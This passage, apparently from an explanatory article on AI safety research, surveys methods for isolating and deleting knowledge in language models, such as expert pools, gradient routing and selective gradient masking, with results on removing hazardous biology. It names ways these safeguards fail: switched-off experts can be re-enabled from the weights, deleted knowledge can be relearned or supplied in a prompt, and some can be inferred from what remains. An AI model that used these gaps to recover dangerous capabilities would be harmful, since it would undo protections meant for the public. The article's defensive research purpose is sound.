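Suppose a layer has four experts whose average probabilities over a document are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool size is two. The pool then contains experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 would normally go to expert 3, but it goes to expert 2 instead. Because all the tokens in a document are restricted to the same pool, a group of experts that often serves medical documents can learn to handle them without the other experts.

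Small-batch load balancing works against this, so Wang and colleagues needed global balancing to keep training stable. They picked a random pool size for each document, from 8 to all 127 routed experts, so that the model would work with subsets of any size.

EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters, was trained on 1 trillion tokens and compared with an ordinary MoE model of the same design. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, only the experts the router used most on a few sample questions were kept. EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point with a quarter of its experts and by about 3 points with an eighth. The ordinary model's score fell by about 10 and 15 points in the same two tests. EMO's use of experts also differed much more between kinds of web page than the ordinary model's did, especially in its later layers.

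The full model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the ordinary one on four of the five test suites, and slightly higher on MMLU. So the separation probably reduces performance slightly, although the full model is said to match the ordinary one.

The more serious problem for removing knowledge is that these tests keep a subject's experts instead of deleting them. A quarter of the experts may be enough to answer biology questions, but the other three-quarters might also be able to answer them. The subsets must also overlap. If 16 subjects each keep 32 of 128 experts, the average expert belongs to four subsets. If each keeps only 16, the average is two. Deleting every expert in biology's subset would therefore take experts away from other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts for gambling, adult content or hazardous biology, but leave this for future work.

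### A quarter of a million experts

Making experts extremely small is another way to reduce how much unrelated knowledge each one holds. Jungwoo Park and colleagues did this in 2025 with Monet, which has 262,144 experts in each layer. That many separate experts would normally need far too many parameters, so Monet builds each expert from two shared halves. Pairing 512 first halves with 512 second halves gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts.

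Park and colleagues reported that they could suppress academic subjects, programming languages and toxic text by switching off the relevant experts, without degrading general performance. This is a finer division than any ordinary MoE model offers. But each expert is made of two halves, and each half is shared with 511 other experts. Switching off an expert therefore stops the model from using those two halves together but leaves their parameters in place, and someone with access to the weights could switch the expert back on.

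### Choosing which parameters learn

Isolation doesn't require experts or a router at all. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control learning directly. In ordinary training, an error signal travels backwards through the network, and every parameter it reaches changes a little. Gradient routing blocks parts of that signal, depending on the text. For the activity $a$ of a layer, the program computes

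$$a' = m \odot a + (1-m) \odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where the mask $m$ contains ones and zeros, and "stop" keeps a value as it is but lets no error signal back through it. The result $a'$ always equals $a$, so the model's prediction doesn't change. Only the neurons with a 1 in the mask pass the signal on.

Cloud and colleagues make a capability removable by adding new neurons, routing the unwanted text to them throughout training, and deleting them at the end. A few more training steps on ordinary text then repair some of the damage.

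The first gradient routing experiment used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and treated any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as unwanted. When every such story was labelled, the most reliable method was data filtering, which means training a new model without the unwanted stories. Gradient routing resisted retraining about as well as the unlearning method RMU, after allowing for the general damage gradient routing had done to the model.

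Gradient routing did better than filtering when some of the forest stories lacked a label. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which the new neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and also run on the unlabelled ones. Because these neurons already help to predict the unlabelled stories, little error remains for the rest of the model to learn from. In a filtered model, all the parameters learn from each unlabelled story.

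A DEMix model didn't have this advantage. Its forest expert ran only on labelled forest stories, and unlabelled ones went to the general expert, which had much more text to learn from. Deleting the forest expert actually lowered the error on forest stories. A strict division between experts protects a collection whose contents are known exactly, as in FlexOlmo, but it works badly for a subject that also appears in unlabelled text.

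Absorption can also take in more than intended. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. The words that came to align with that dimension included "Sacramento" but also "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Deleting the dimension to remove knowledge of California would probably also damage knowledge of those other states.

The most realistic test was on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then measured the loss, in nats, on hazardous biology papers and on ordinary educational web text.

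| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and brief retraining on virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Ordinary educational text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion itself damaged ordinary text more than biology, so the neurons had clearly been used for much more than virology. Biology was worse affected only after the repair, when perplexity was about 20% above its original level on the biology papers and 3% above it on ordinary text. The loss on biology stayed higher even with the 20 routed words left out. This is evidence of some isolation, but the model had recovered most of its ability to predict the papers after retraining on just two of them.

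*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found similar problems when it used gradient masking to isolate repeated passages in dedicated neurons. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed. Removing them harmed its predictions on other text more as training went on, evidently because the rest of the network had come to rely on them.

### A mask that leaves the signal intact

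Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *Beyond Data Filtering* with a new version of the method, called selective gradient masking. It reserves one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and applies a different rule to each group of texts.

| Text | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the reserved ones |
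| Labelled as acceptable | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second row teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, so that deleting them should do less damage.

For unwanted text, the program computes the full error signal, then discards the changes to the unreserved parameters. In the original method, a blocked neuron in layer 10, for example, also cuts off the signal to reserved neurons in layer 5 that would have passed through it, so those neurons learn from an incomplete signal. The original method also leaves some layers unmasked and lets unwanted text change the matrices that write each layer's output. These matrices stay in the model after the deletion.

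Shilov and colleagues tested how well the new method works when labels are missing by training a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, had no label, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts leakage, which here is $0.965/144 \approx 0.7\%$. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every text that gets past the filter.

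Leakage was lower in larger models, but the models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, because the two languages have few words in common. Even so, Shilov and colleagues trained the embeddings on both languages, so the vectors for Spanish words remained in the model after the deletion.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Their second experiment is closer to removing a subject. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where a classifier had labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. They compared selective masking with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

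They express each result as a loss of training computation. A figure of 38% means that the model predicts that text as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on other subjects because the computation saved by filtering went to training on those subjects. Selective masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues also found that errors on biology rose across many words, not just a few.

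Biology didn't meet the definition of functional isolation, though, because the loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%, far from zero. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since an article on kidney disease contains a good deal of biology, and a model without that biology will do worse on the article. The weak filter's 7% loss is an imperfect estimate of the unavoidable part, because the model trained with that filter could still learn biology from the medical articles.

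The effect on other subjects is more encouraging. Selective masking lost about 5% there (the paper also says 6%), whereas the original form of gradient routing finished training at about the level the weak filter had reached a fifth of the way through.

To test whether the models still held hidden biology knowledge, they trained each finished model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did.

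| Method | Training steps needed | Biology tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original Wikipedia text contained about 137 million tokens labelled as biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The masked model therefore needed about two-thirds of that amount to recover, while the model treated with RMU needed less than a tenth. A model that was only suppressing its knowledge of biology should recover much faster than one that had never seen the articles, and the masked model didn't. Of the removal tests on language models described so far, this one gives the best evidence that knowledge of a subject had left the model.

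The result also came from dense models. No router chose the reserved neurons, which ran on every unlabelled text. A router may save computation, but the deletion worked because a rule set which parameters could learn from which text.

### Keeping the knowledge for some users

Selective masking can in principle produce two models from one training run, because the developer can also keep a full version with the reserved parameters in place. A hospital might use the full version while the public uses the other. With the strictest masking, however, the full version was poor at biology, doing only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Training on the biology articles could change only one attention head and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer. Letting it change some of the shared matrices too made the full version much better at biology, but worsened the trade-off between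 forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed for this purpose. Each layer has a large core block, which always runs, and several smaller modules for sensitive subjects. The label on the training text determines which modules run and which parameters are updated, so there is again no learned router. After training, a developer can switch each module on or off. With four modules, one model offers $2^4 = 16$ combinations, whereas filtering would require 16 separate training runs. Roland and colleagues report that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a single model can approximate several models that were each trained with a different category of dangerous text filtered out. They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used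 it in its production models.

Larger experiments don't isolate what a model learns in its main training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. It routes new learning into adapters attached to a frozen model that has finished its main training. Deleting an adapter can remove a behavior that the model learned after its main training, but any virology it learned before then stays in the frozen part.

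Nearly all of these methods also need labels for at least some of the text, and good labels are expensive. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the dangerous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are dangerous. Filtering with it removes over 8% of the training text. Absorption makes missed documents less harmful, but a harmless document labeled as dangerous still trains only the module, so what was learned from it is lost when the module is removed.

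### What a model can still work out

Even a perfect deletion removes only what the model learned from certain texts. A history of whaling may mention that whales suckle their young, and a dictionary may define mammals as animals that do so. A model that had lost everything it learned from biology articles could still conclude that whales are mammals.

Cloud and colleagues raise a more worrying version of this problem. General biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon, so a model trained without the weapons texts may still be able to reconstruct the missing information. Removing all the biology would be safer but would make the model useless to biologists. They argue only that routing could offer a better compromise between safety and usefulness.

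A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is, and they recommend using their method as one safeguard among several. In an online discussion of the method by Roland and colleagues, one participant replied that the user of a virology-free model would have to supply millions of tokens of virology, and that the developer of a closed model could watch for such requests. That makes misuse harder but gives little protection once anyone can download the weights and run the model privately.

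None of the tests above measures how much a model can infer. Loss on biology articles shows how well the model predicts them, and retraining shows how quickly it relearns to predict them. A test of inference would give the model only facts from the subjects it kept and ask questions whose answers follow from those facts in several steps. The same test should be given to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. If both models answered correctly, the deletion could have been complete, but the model would still be able to infer the deleted knowledge.
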